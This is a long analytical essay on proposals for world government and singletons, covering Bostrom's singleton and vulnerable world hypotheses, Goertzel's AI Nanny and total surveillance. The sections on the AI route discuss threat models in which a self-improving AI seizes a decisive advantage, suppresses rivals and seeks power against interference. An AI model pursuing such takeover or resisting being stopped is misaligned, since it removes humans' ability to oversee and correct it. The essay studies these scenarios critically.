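*a*/(*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.6 percent and *b* is 0.2 percent, that is 75 percent. It reaches 100 percent only if *b* is zero. Wendt allows for setbacks, and believes that the world would recover even from conquest by another Hitler. But he also says that an embryo becomes an adult unless disease or death intervenes, and the increasingly destructive weapons that push his process forward could also end it. Without a date, no delay could count against his forecast. His article is more convincing as an account of why empires and armed truces are unstable than as a prediction.

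### Deudney's mutual restraint and Craig's monopoly of force

Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons have left independent states unable to protect their people. He argues that as weapons became more destructive, people needed larger political units to be safe, and that even a continent-sized country is now too small. He does not think a world government is inevitable. He also fears a strong one, because governments have killed their own subjects in enormous numbers and nobody could escape a murderous world state.

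He therefore looks for a way out of anarchy that puts no one in charge. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he calls such an order "negarchy", a system in which the members restrain each other through divided powers, binding laws and strong arms control institutions. He again thinks the lack of foreign enemies makes this possible. His model is the American union before the Civil War, in which the states kept their militias and the federal army was tiny. Because that union broke down into civil war, it is an awkward model for a system meant to make war impossible.

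Craig replied in 2019 that only a state with a monopoly on war-making weapons would be enough. If Russia or China kept its missiles, Deudney's institutions could not make it obey a law it seriously wanted to break. They would have to give way or go to war, which is already the situation today. To deter such a power, they would also need their own missiles and central command, which would turn them into the kind of state Deudney wants to avoid.

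If all the nuclear powers did join, they would ask who was in charge. Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry have called elsewhere for American power to promote a worldwide victory of liberalism. Craig argues that Russia and China would see Deudney's arms control system as American rule, just as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. He considers and rejects two solutions. The West could wait for every country to become liberal, which might never happen, or the United States could seek enough nuclear superiority to force them to, which might start the war everyone is trying to prevent. He concludes that the great powers must found a world state by compromise, even if it is not liberal.

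Craig is right that a partial system leaves the most dangerous states outside, but he is less convincing when he treats anything short of a monopoly as useless. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under mutual inspection, with no government above them. The treaty also illustrates his point, because the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and no institution could make either side comply. Even so, the treaty had removed a class of weapons from Europe for three decades.

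Craig's own solution, a world state, faces most of the difficulties he finds in Deudney's. Its inspectors would have as much trouble finding a hidden warhead as any others, and its monopoly could fail without their knowing. Moscow, Beijing and Washington would all ask who controlled the state. On tyranny, Craig says only that it is better to accept the need for a world state and then think of ways to keep it from becoming tyrannical.

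Some federalists reject a world state that holds every nuclear weapon. The World Government Research Network's *New Thinking on an Old Dream* concedes that such a state would carry an unacceptable danger of totalitarian rule, and defends a limited world government instead. If Craig is right about force, that limited government could not stop a nuclear power from going to war. A government able to disarm every state could also oppress them all, and neither Deudney nor Craig has found a convincing way to give a government the first power without the second.

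### What the long nuclear peace shows

The atomic scientists had said the choice was between one world and none. Eighty years later there are nine nuclear powers and no world government, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The prediction was wrong for the scientists' own lifetimes, but whether the world must eventually unite or be destroyed is still an open question, and the record can only change how likely that seems.

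Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 5 percent. Each figure then becomes more or less probable depending on how likely eighty years without nuclear war would be if it were correct.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war | Weight in 1945 | Weight after 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 67% |
| 1% | 45% | 33% | 32% |
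| 5% | 2% | 33% | 1% |

The peace nearly rules out the highest figure and lowers the estimated chance of a nuclear war in the following century from about 57 percent to about 28 percent. A 28 percent risk would still be alarming, and nobody knows whether the starting weights were reasonable.

Close calls are also evidence of how likely nuclear war is. The United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, in a dispute that Craig considers minor compared with the basic security of either country. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If it was one in three, that crisis alone was as dangerous as eighty years at a risk of 0.5 percent a year. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that a computer warning of American missiles was false. He had only minutes and was partly guessing,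 and another officer might have guessed differently. This weakens the optimistic argument that these episodes show people stepping back at the critical moment.

If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive to study the record would find that none had happened, however dangerous the period had been, so the record would be weak evidence of the risk. This matters less because a war in the 1950s would have left many survivors, and most studies of later wars expect some as well.

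If luck played a large part in keeping the peace, that peace is poor evidence that deterrence can be trusted for centuries. Even a steady risk of 0.1 percent a year makes nuclear war more likely than not within about 700 years. But this risk does not show that a world state is the answer, because fewer missiles on high alert, better warning systems and direct lines between leaders would also reduce the reliance on luck without requiring anyone to surrender sovereignty. A world state could also become a dictatorship, and if that risk were 0.1 percent a year, dictatorship would be more likely than not over the same period.

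## 2002 to 2014: the singleton, a world order with one top decision-maker

The federalists and the realists wanted a single authority to prevent war between states. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who later ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, came to the idea because he was worried about evolution. He introduced the word "singleton" in an appendix to *Existential Risks*, his 2002 paper on disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

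Human evolution is slow because a generation takes at least fifteen years. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost at once, so they would evolve much faster. Bostrom feared that minds that put everything into growth would crowd out those that spent something on unproductive "hobbies", which might include most of what people value. Two such populations might start out equal, with one growing by 5 percent a year and the other by 4 percent because of its hobbies. The hobbyists' share would then fall from 50 percent to 28 percent after a century and to less than 1 percent after five. They would still get richer in absolute terms if property rights held, but otherwise the faster-growing population might take what they have, and the hobbyists would die out.

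A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a society without such a tax would outgrow it. Bostrom concluded that the protection might work only if there were a single independent agent at the highest level. The argument assumes that hobbies slow growth. Bostrom admitted that play presumably evolved in humans and other primates because it was useful. It might go on being useful, but he argued that nothing guarantees this.

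### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It would be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

The definition does not mention legitimacy, law or people, so a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine that no one could threaten or thwart could each qualify. Bostrom also included a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. He counted even a case in which all advanced cultures share the same basic values, because the values and the people who hold them would together form an "agency" in his broad sense. An entry by Pablo on the Effective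 Altruism Forum offers a simpler test, which is whether humanity behaves roughly like one coherent agent.

His strangest example is a moral code that enforces itself. The code tells its followers to favour other followers, so people outside it have a reason to join. Suppose the favours are worth 100 to a person when everyone follows the code, and obeying it costs 30. If a fraction *f* of people follow it and they can always spot an impostor, joining pays when 100*f* is more than 30, or once 30 percent have joined. If they spot an impostor only with probability *p*, honest obedience pays when

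100*fp* > 30

At *p* = 0.5, the code spreads by itself only once 60 percent of the population has adopted it. At *p* = 0.2, honest obedience is never the better choice, even if everyone else obeys. Bostrom's example therefore depends on good monitoring, and he adds that the code must be detailed enough to coordinate all of society.

Some of the arrangements in earlier sections would not pass his test.

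| Arrangement | Can it stop every threat to its supremacy? | Does it control major features of the world? | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | No, and five members have a veto | No | No |
| Clark and Sohn's federation | Only if its inspectors find the hidden weapons | Partly, through disarmament and limited taxes | Doubtful |
| World dictatorship | Yes, if it is secure | Yes | Yes |
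| Superintelligent machine | Yes, if nothing can thwart it | Yes, even if it rarely intervenes | Yes |
| Universal moral code | Yes, if followers can detect and punish violations | Only if the code is detailed enough | Possibly |

Bostrom describes world government as one of many types of singleton. By his definition, though, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. He also warns against picturing a singleton as a huge bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise remain almost undetectable in daily life.

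The breadth of the concept is useful for asking how many independent powers the future will contain, but much less useful for deciding what to hope for. Someone who says that humanity needs a singleton has not yet said whether it should be a republic or a tyranny, which was the main worry of critics of world government.

### What one decision-maker could solve, and what it could ruin

Bostrom argues that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and he lists four that matter for the long-term future. The most familiar is the arms race. An authority over both A and B in the earlier payoff table could order them to disarm and make sure they did. Bostrom was thinking of future weapons as well as nuclear ones, especially those built with nanotechnology, which would assemble machines atom by atom.

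He did not think this always required a singleton. In 2002 he imagined that a laboratory had built such an assembler, that others would soon follow, and that someone would eventually use one to make self-copying machines that destroyed the biosphere. He argued that most countries might accept controls, and that a powerful country or coalition should pressure the rest to join and, as a last resort, attack them. This would require much less than a world government, but the coalition would have to judge correctly a danger that nobody had yet seen.

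Another problem is a race to colonise space. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled how colonists would behave if they could not travel faster than light in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He reasoned that the frontier would fill with the descendants of whoever spread most effectively, whatever most people back home preferred. Bostrom took the model to predict that colonists would burn up the resources of the cosmos unless a singleton restrained them. In a later version, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the mix of behaviour on the frontier would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated during a crucial era.

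The speed of light also makes it harder for a singleton to enforce its rules. If a colony 100 light years away broke them, a government on Earth would find out a century later, and its reply would take another century to arrive. The government would have to ensure the colonists' obedience before they left, perhaps by sending machines that could not disobey.

A singleton could also prevent extreme inequality, which could arise, for example, if one state or small group gained a technology that let it take most of the world's resources. Bostrom notes that this state or group might itself become a singleton, so he argues for forming a fair one beforehand. Finally, by changing what the environment rewards, a singleton could correct the harmful evolution that led him to the idea.

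In all four cases the singleton is able to help, but it must also be willing to. Bostrom says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and his list of drawbacks begins with the danger of a bad one. He reasons that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its people or inspire reform, which is close to Somin's later argument about competition and exit.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it, which would help it discover its own mistakes. This variety would offer little protection if the singleton turned malicious, because it would exist only with the singleton's permission. *Existential Risks* had already listed a stable, repressive world regime among the ways humanity could lose its future.

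Singletons could also have more ordinary drawbacks. Some would add layers of bureaucracy whose burden might outweigh the benefits of coordination. Trying to create a singleton by force could start a war with the powers it would absorb, though Bostrom adds that trying to prevent one could also do harm.

### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 Bostrom called this an open question but thought it more likely true than not.

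Bostrom's historical evidence is the growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city states and nation states, and then to regional alliances and international organisations. If the trend continues far enough, it ends in one unit. In his 2002 paper, he had warned against assuming that evolution always leads to greater complexity, because the history of life on Earth is a single case and we could only have observed a history that produced us. His extrapolation deserves some of the same caution, since it also relies on one trend on one planet.

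The trend is also less steady than the list suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 193 by 2011, largely because empires broke up. Much of the earlier growth came about because chiefdoms and kingdoms often merged to defend themselves against a neighbour or conquer one. A world state would have no neighbour, so that motive would be missing at the last step. A trend towards fewer and larger powers could just as well stop at two or three that hold each other in check.

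Bostrom also expected some technologies to make a singleton easier to form, including better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI, though he thought cryptography might make central control harder. He thought public support could grow too, especially after a catastrophe, and pointed out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. That example is also a reason for doubt, because both organisations left armies under their members' control even after wars that killed tens of millions of people.

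The best argument for the hypothesis is that a singleton might be permanent. Bostrom thought a singleton could make itself perpetually stable. If so, a world of many powers would have endless chances to become a singleton, and the change would never be reversed. Even a small chance each year would add up, unless extinction or the settlement of space beyond any central authority's reach came first. The same formula applied to Wendt's world state, and Bostrom's forecast is also hard to test because it has no date. Bostrom's claim is more likely to be true than Wendt's because it requires only one dominant agency, while Wendt's world state has to win recognition from its citizens. Bostrom's outcome would also be much less reassuring, since a singleton could rule without that recognition.

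### The route through AI

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how a singleton might arise quickly and without anyone's consent. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide she wrote for an online reading group, sets out the relevant chapter. The route has three steps:

1. An AI system becomes able to improve itself and passes rapidly from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Bostrom calls this a takeoff, and a fast one might take days.
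2. The project that built it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.
3. The project, or the AI itself, uses the advantage to suppress its rivals.

The argument for the first step usually rests on recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) observes that the result would be "at least one" very powerful agent. That leaves open why there would be only one, which Bostrom explains by the speed of the improvement.

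If two projects follow the same path, with the second a time *L* behind, and their capability doubles every *T*, the leader is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the second. Bostrom's historical examples suggested that leading projects are typically a few months to a few years ahead, so the table uses an assumed lead of six months.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times |
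| 3 months | 4 times |
| Month | 64 times |
| Week | About 67 million times |

An ordinary lead could therefore be decisive in a very fast takeoff but hardly matter in a slow one. Leaks and published research would narrow the lead, and sabotaging rivals would widen it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's guide, doubted that any realistic lead would be large enough. New technologies usually spread, because an inventor earns more by selling them widely than by keeping them private. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That takes a little over 13 doublings, so a six-month lead would be enough only if the team's productivity doubled about every two weeks.

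One reader replied that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it could steal, or if it concentrated on defeating armies. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm take theirs. He allowed that a sudden change in what counts as valuable could matter. If research by AI abruptly became most of the economy, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent.

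In the same discussion, another reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered a large empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others pointed out that disease and many thousands of local allies had helped them, which weakens the example as evidence about technology alone. The example is still relevant because an AI could also look for allies, and the conquests suggest that an intruder can win by exploiting divisions among much larger groups.

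An actor with an advantage also might not use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* treats the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a missed opportunity to create a singleton. The advantage was probably not decisive, since the American stockpile was still small in 1947 and the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its industry and territory to Germany in 1941 and 1942. American leaders also had moral objections to attacking, and a democracy at peace would have found such a war hard to sustain.

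Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage. People are often cautious about huge gambles, and the members of a government may disagree. If success and destruction were equally likely, most governments would refuse to gamble on world control, but an AI that maximised its average result would accept whenever it valued that control at more than twice what it already had. This is a reasonable warning about one kind of AI, but it does not establish that developers will build that kind. The danger that people would use AI to seize power is separate.

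### Hanson's case for many actors

Hanson had been disputing the first step for years. He debated it in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had founded an institute to study the risks of superintelligence, and they and colleagues later published the exchanges as a book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts. In that scenario, a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big improvement in its AI's design, and the team and its AI together quickly outgrow everyone else.

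Hanson doesn't deny that AI could make the economy grow far faster, but he asks how one project could innovate faster than all the others combined when all of them are looking for the same improvements and can buy each other's products. He sees intelligence as many separate skills, each of which takes work to improve. Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, said he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. A project that kept its discoveries secret would also give up the income from selling them.

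*What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) argued that the scenario combines three rare things: a very sudden advance, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But an AI able to improve itself might well bring a sudden advance and broad ability together. If those two always came together, the chance would be one in a hundred. The argument still has force, but less than it would if the three were independent.

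Hanson also relies on history. He has identified a few great accelerations in economic growth, and infers that the next transition would take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal dangerous faults in AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts the trend but asks what justifies extending it to a new kind of technology. Bostrom's argument from the growth of bands into states faces the same difficulty, and neither man can resolve it by choosing a different historical trend.

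Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly support Hanson's view of how quickly ideas spread. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on several tests, about four months after OpenAI had previewed it. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their systems had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026 no developer had anything like a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models close to the best available, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were some months behind.

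Other evidence counts against Hanson's picture. A few very large companies train the leading models, which are general systems that write software, prove theorems and draft contracts without a separate module for each task. These models also do a growing share of their developers' research, which is how a fast takeoff would begin. Companies have stronger models than the ones they release, so public comparisons may understate the leader's lead. The presence of several similar rivals in a period of moderate growth is good evidence against a sudden takeover from a small laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about a period in which capability doubles every week, when a gap of a few months would be enormous.

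If no such period comes, many powerful AI systems may share the world. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) uses "polytheism" for futures in which several AIs reach a fairly stable balance, and "monotheism" for a singleton. Grace adds that even an AI far more capable than all of humanity would not necessarily be a singleton, because different people could control different copies of it.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

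The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed deliberately creating something like a temporary singleton. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he wanted to delay the Singularity, the point at which superintelligent machines would transform the world beyond prediction. A later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considered using such a system to prevent the Singularity forever.

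Goertzel's AI Nanny would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, a level he regarded as only mildly superhuman. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a large force of robots. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would work to end disease and scarcity and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

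Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with it, and that human institutions are becoming less able to keep watch. He also thought a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. His case depends on a Nanny being much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably shares human values, because the Nanny would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself.

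Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at Yudkowsky's institute, disputed this. *Nanny AI* reports their argument that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Does Humanity Need an AI-Nanny* liked the cap on intelligence as a short-term safeguard during testing, but thought that an AI with full control of the world would be nearly as dangerous with the cap as without it. These objections seem right, because a ban on self-improvement removes only one source of error. The builders would still have to specify correctly what the Nanny may do to people before they gave it power over everyone.

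Goertzel answered many objections, with mixed success. He replied to the worry that the Nanny would become a tyrant by saying that power's corrupting effect is a fact about human psychology. He also dismissed an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that AI systems would seek power and resources, saying it applied mainly to AIs that compete with others of similar strength. But Omohundro's argument applies more widely, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. Goertzel's design includes an instruction for the Nanny to suppress whatever might stop it. He answered only "Oops" to the possibility that someone would discover a fatal flaw after the Nanny had taken charge.

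Goertzel accepted that his plan would need a world government, "sort of". Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the dangers, as the atomic scientists had in 1945. His plan partly resembles Bostrom's later High-tech Panopticon, in which AI monitors everyone in real time, but the Nanny would also make the decisions. Goertzel never liked the idea much, and called it odious but perhaps necessary. In a later interview, The Trajectory's *Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good*, he was sceptical even of regulating the kind of AI that his Nanny would have had to police.

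## 2018 to 2025: Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for total surveillance

Bostrom developed Goertzel's worry about the destructive power of small groups much more carefully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he circulated in 2018 and published in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

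Bostrom's main example of luck is the atomic bomb, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. He imagines that Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery could set off a nuclear explosion. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After a few cities were destroyed, the authorities might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for possessing them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. The Atomic Development Authority proposed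 in 1946 would have been useless in such a world, because it could have owned every uranium mine but could not have controlled materials as common as glass.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The last phrase is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

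- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes what the group is doing.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all when vital security interests are at stake.
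- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments pursue their own interests, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The condition is broader than anarchy in international relations, because it also includes states' limited control over individuals. Even well-governed countries fail to prevent some murders, and that failure would matter far more if every murderer could destroy a city.

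Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. In 2026, 15 percent is about 1.2 billion people, more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. Bostrom set the threshold well short of extinction because he wanted it to mark a disaster just bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. The low threshold makes the hypothesis more likely to be true. But because humanity could recover from losing 15 percent of its people, it also weakens the case for any remedy that might be irreversible, such as one that could lead to a permanent dictatorship.

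### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | "Easy nukes", made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating capability | "Safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming", with a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
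| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter |

Whether a weapon creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how much harm each attack does as well as how easy it is. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions in that time, one successful team could devastate civilization.

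In a Type 2a vulnerability, the dangerous actors are usually governments, and their motives can be ordinary. The Cold War would have been much less stable if each side could easily have tracked the other's submarines and neither could have detected a missile launch. Fear alone might then have led either side to attack. Bostrom also gives a possible case from AI, in which a leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless.

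Type 0 is the strangest category, but it has some basis in history. Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not. The Bikini bomb of 1954 was two and a half times as powerful as American scientists had calculated, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. A similar mistake in the earlier calculation could have ended life on Earth. Bostrom reserves Type 0 for cases in which even perfectly coordinated people would go ahead. If American leaders had known of a 1 percent risk and tested the first atomic bomb anyway for fear of Hitler, he would class a resulting disaster mainly as Type 2a.

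### Which remedies fit which dangers

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, creating extremely effective policing and establishing effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to invention, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe. But he wants to slow especially dangerous work, such as finding cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, and speed up protective technologies such as disease monitoring.

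He expects little from changing motives, at least against Type 1 dangers. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require, so he treats one, ten, a hundred and a thousand as about equally likely. On that assumption, the risk is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of would-be destroyers. If there are 8,200 of them, about one in a million of today's population, halving the number multiplies the risk by

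log 4,100 / log 8,200 ≈ 0.92

which is a reduction of about 8 percent. Even removing 99 percent of them would only halve the risk.

That leaves policing and governance, which address different types of vulnerability.

| Type | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential | Also needed if some states will not police their own people |
| 2a | Little direct help, and might make war between states worse | Essential |
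| 2b | Needed only if the harmful acts are hard to detect or punish afterwards | Needed when states leave the costly work to each other |
| 0 | No reliable help | No reliable help |

Bostrom's clearest case for needing both policing of individuals and authority over states is a pathogen that any malicious person could make and that would kill billions. If one country refused to monitor its citizens because it valued privacy, everyone else would be in danger. He compares such a country, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other countries would therefore need a way to compel it to monitor its citizens.

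Bostrom concludes that policing and governance together would protect against most vulnerabilities. The main exception is Type 0, because by definition even a well-coordinated world would make the mistake. More caution could help there, as long as nobody less cautious then obtained the technology.

Like a world federation, the authority he describes would have power over only a few matters. But it would have to make every state watch its citizens continuously, so it would reach much further into daily life than anything Clark and Sohn proposed. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would also be enough. Critics of world government had long suspected that it would lead to the rule of one country, and his argument does not rule that out.

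### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. It is named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century prison design, in which an unseen guard could look into any cell. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector, a drone or armed police.

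People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. Encrypting a message would not hide it, since the cameras would record the keyboard and the screen. As safeguards, software blurs intimate body parts and can conceal faces and names until investigators need them, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers. In one variant, a random group of 100 citizens would view an anonymous clip, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten thought it worth investigating. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers how people might use such a system.

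Bostrom says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. He doesn't explain where the $140 comes from. The claim is true if average GDP per person is above $14,000. That depends on whether economists convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poor countries. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world output both ways.

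| | Total cost at $140 each | Share of GDP at market rates | Share of GDP at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, about 7.8 billion people | $1.09 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026, about 8.2 billion people | $1.15 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

So the claim was true only at purchasing power parity when Bostrom published the paper. It is now true by both measures if the price is still $140, though part of the change is due to inflation. Neither measure is exact, because cameras and chips sell at world prices while officers' wages vary by country. The average also hides differences in what countries could pay. In a country with output of $1,000 a head, $140 is 14 percent of GDP, so rich countries would have to pay for much of the system.

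The officers could cost more than the equipment, so the price depends heavily on how often the software raises false alerts. Suppose an officer costs $10 an hour and takes five minutes to review each alert. At one alert per person a month, the reviews cost $10 per person a year. At one a day, they cost about $300, more than twice the entire budget.

### False alarms and missed attackers

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, and that no threat of punishment would stop them. One in a million of 8.2 billion people is 8,200. Imagine a test that recognises every one of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 8.2 million innocent people, so the proportion of flagged people who are actually dangerous would be

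8,200 / (8,200 + 8,200,000) ≈ 0.1 percent

or one in about a thousand.

This might be tolerable if a flag only led an officer to take a closer look. If officers cleared 99 percent of the innocent people, 82,000 would still be flagged, or ten for every dangerous person. But that calculation assumes the officers and the software make unrelated mistakes. If the software mistakes a chemist's ordinary work for bomb-making, an officer may well do the same.

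The same test would be disastrous if everyone it flagged were imprisoned. Bostrom mentions that a frightened state without universal monitoring might lock up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He predicts, without recommending it, that after several cities had been destroyed the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The imagined test wrongly flags ten times too many people to meet even that standard. A test that met it could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000, and would still put 820,000 innocent people in prison.

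Bostrom suggests milder alternatives, such as keeping suspects away from dangerous materials or making only people on a watch list wear the tags. Tagging 8.2 million people at $140 each would cost about $1.1 billion a year, a thousandth of the cost of tagging everyone. But the watch list would have to include nearly all the dangerous people, because the officers would not see anyone missing from it.

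How many attackers the system could afford to miss depends on the weapon. If each attacker killed a million people, 8,200 attackers could kill everyone on Earth, and stopping slightly more than 85 percent of them would keep the deaths below Bostrom's threshold. If one attack could kill billions, the police would have to stop them all. When the chance of missing each attacker is *m*, the chance of stopping all 8,200 is

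(1 − *m*)^8,200

If all 8,200 made an attempt, a system that missed one attacker in 1,000 would almost certainly let at least one through. The chance of stopping them all would rise to 44 percent if the system missed one in 10,000, and to 92 percent if it missed one in 100,000. If only 100 made an attempt, a system that missed one in 1,000 would have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all. Even so, the system works best against weapons of middling power, where stopping only some attacks still saves many lives, and is least dependable against the weapons that would most justify building it.

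### Why Bostrom would not simply wait

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis counts in favour of total surveillance and stronger global governance, roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true, but he does not conclude that either would be right on balance. He also lists some of the drawbacks. Despots could protect themselves from revolt, an intolerant majority could persecute people who live differently, and everyone might become duller and more guarded. A bad world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better alternative.

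Critics who treat the Panopticon as Bostrom's policy proposal therefore go too far. The misreading is understandable, because he writes in the paper's opening summary that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He also devotes far more of the paper to the reasons for these powers than to the reasons against them, which he says are already well known.

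Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a specific danger to appear and still act in time. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet after decades of effort they had agreed on only limited disarmament. Negotiations take time, and one government may change its mind while another is still deciding. Some dangers also can't be explained to the public without revealing how to cause them. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Bostrom imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a result and, the following week, a blogger explaining how anyone could use it for mass murder.

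Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to activate it, but argues that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a hasty and more dangerous project in a crisis.

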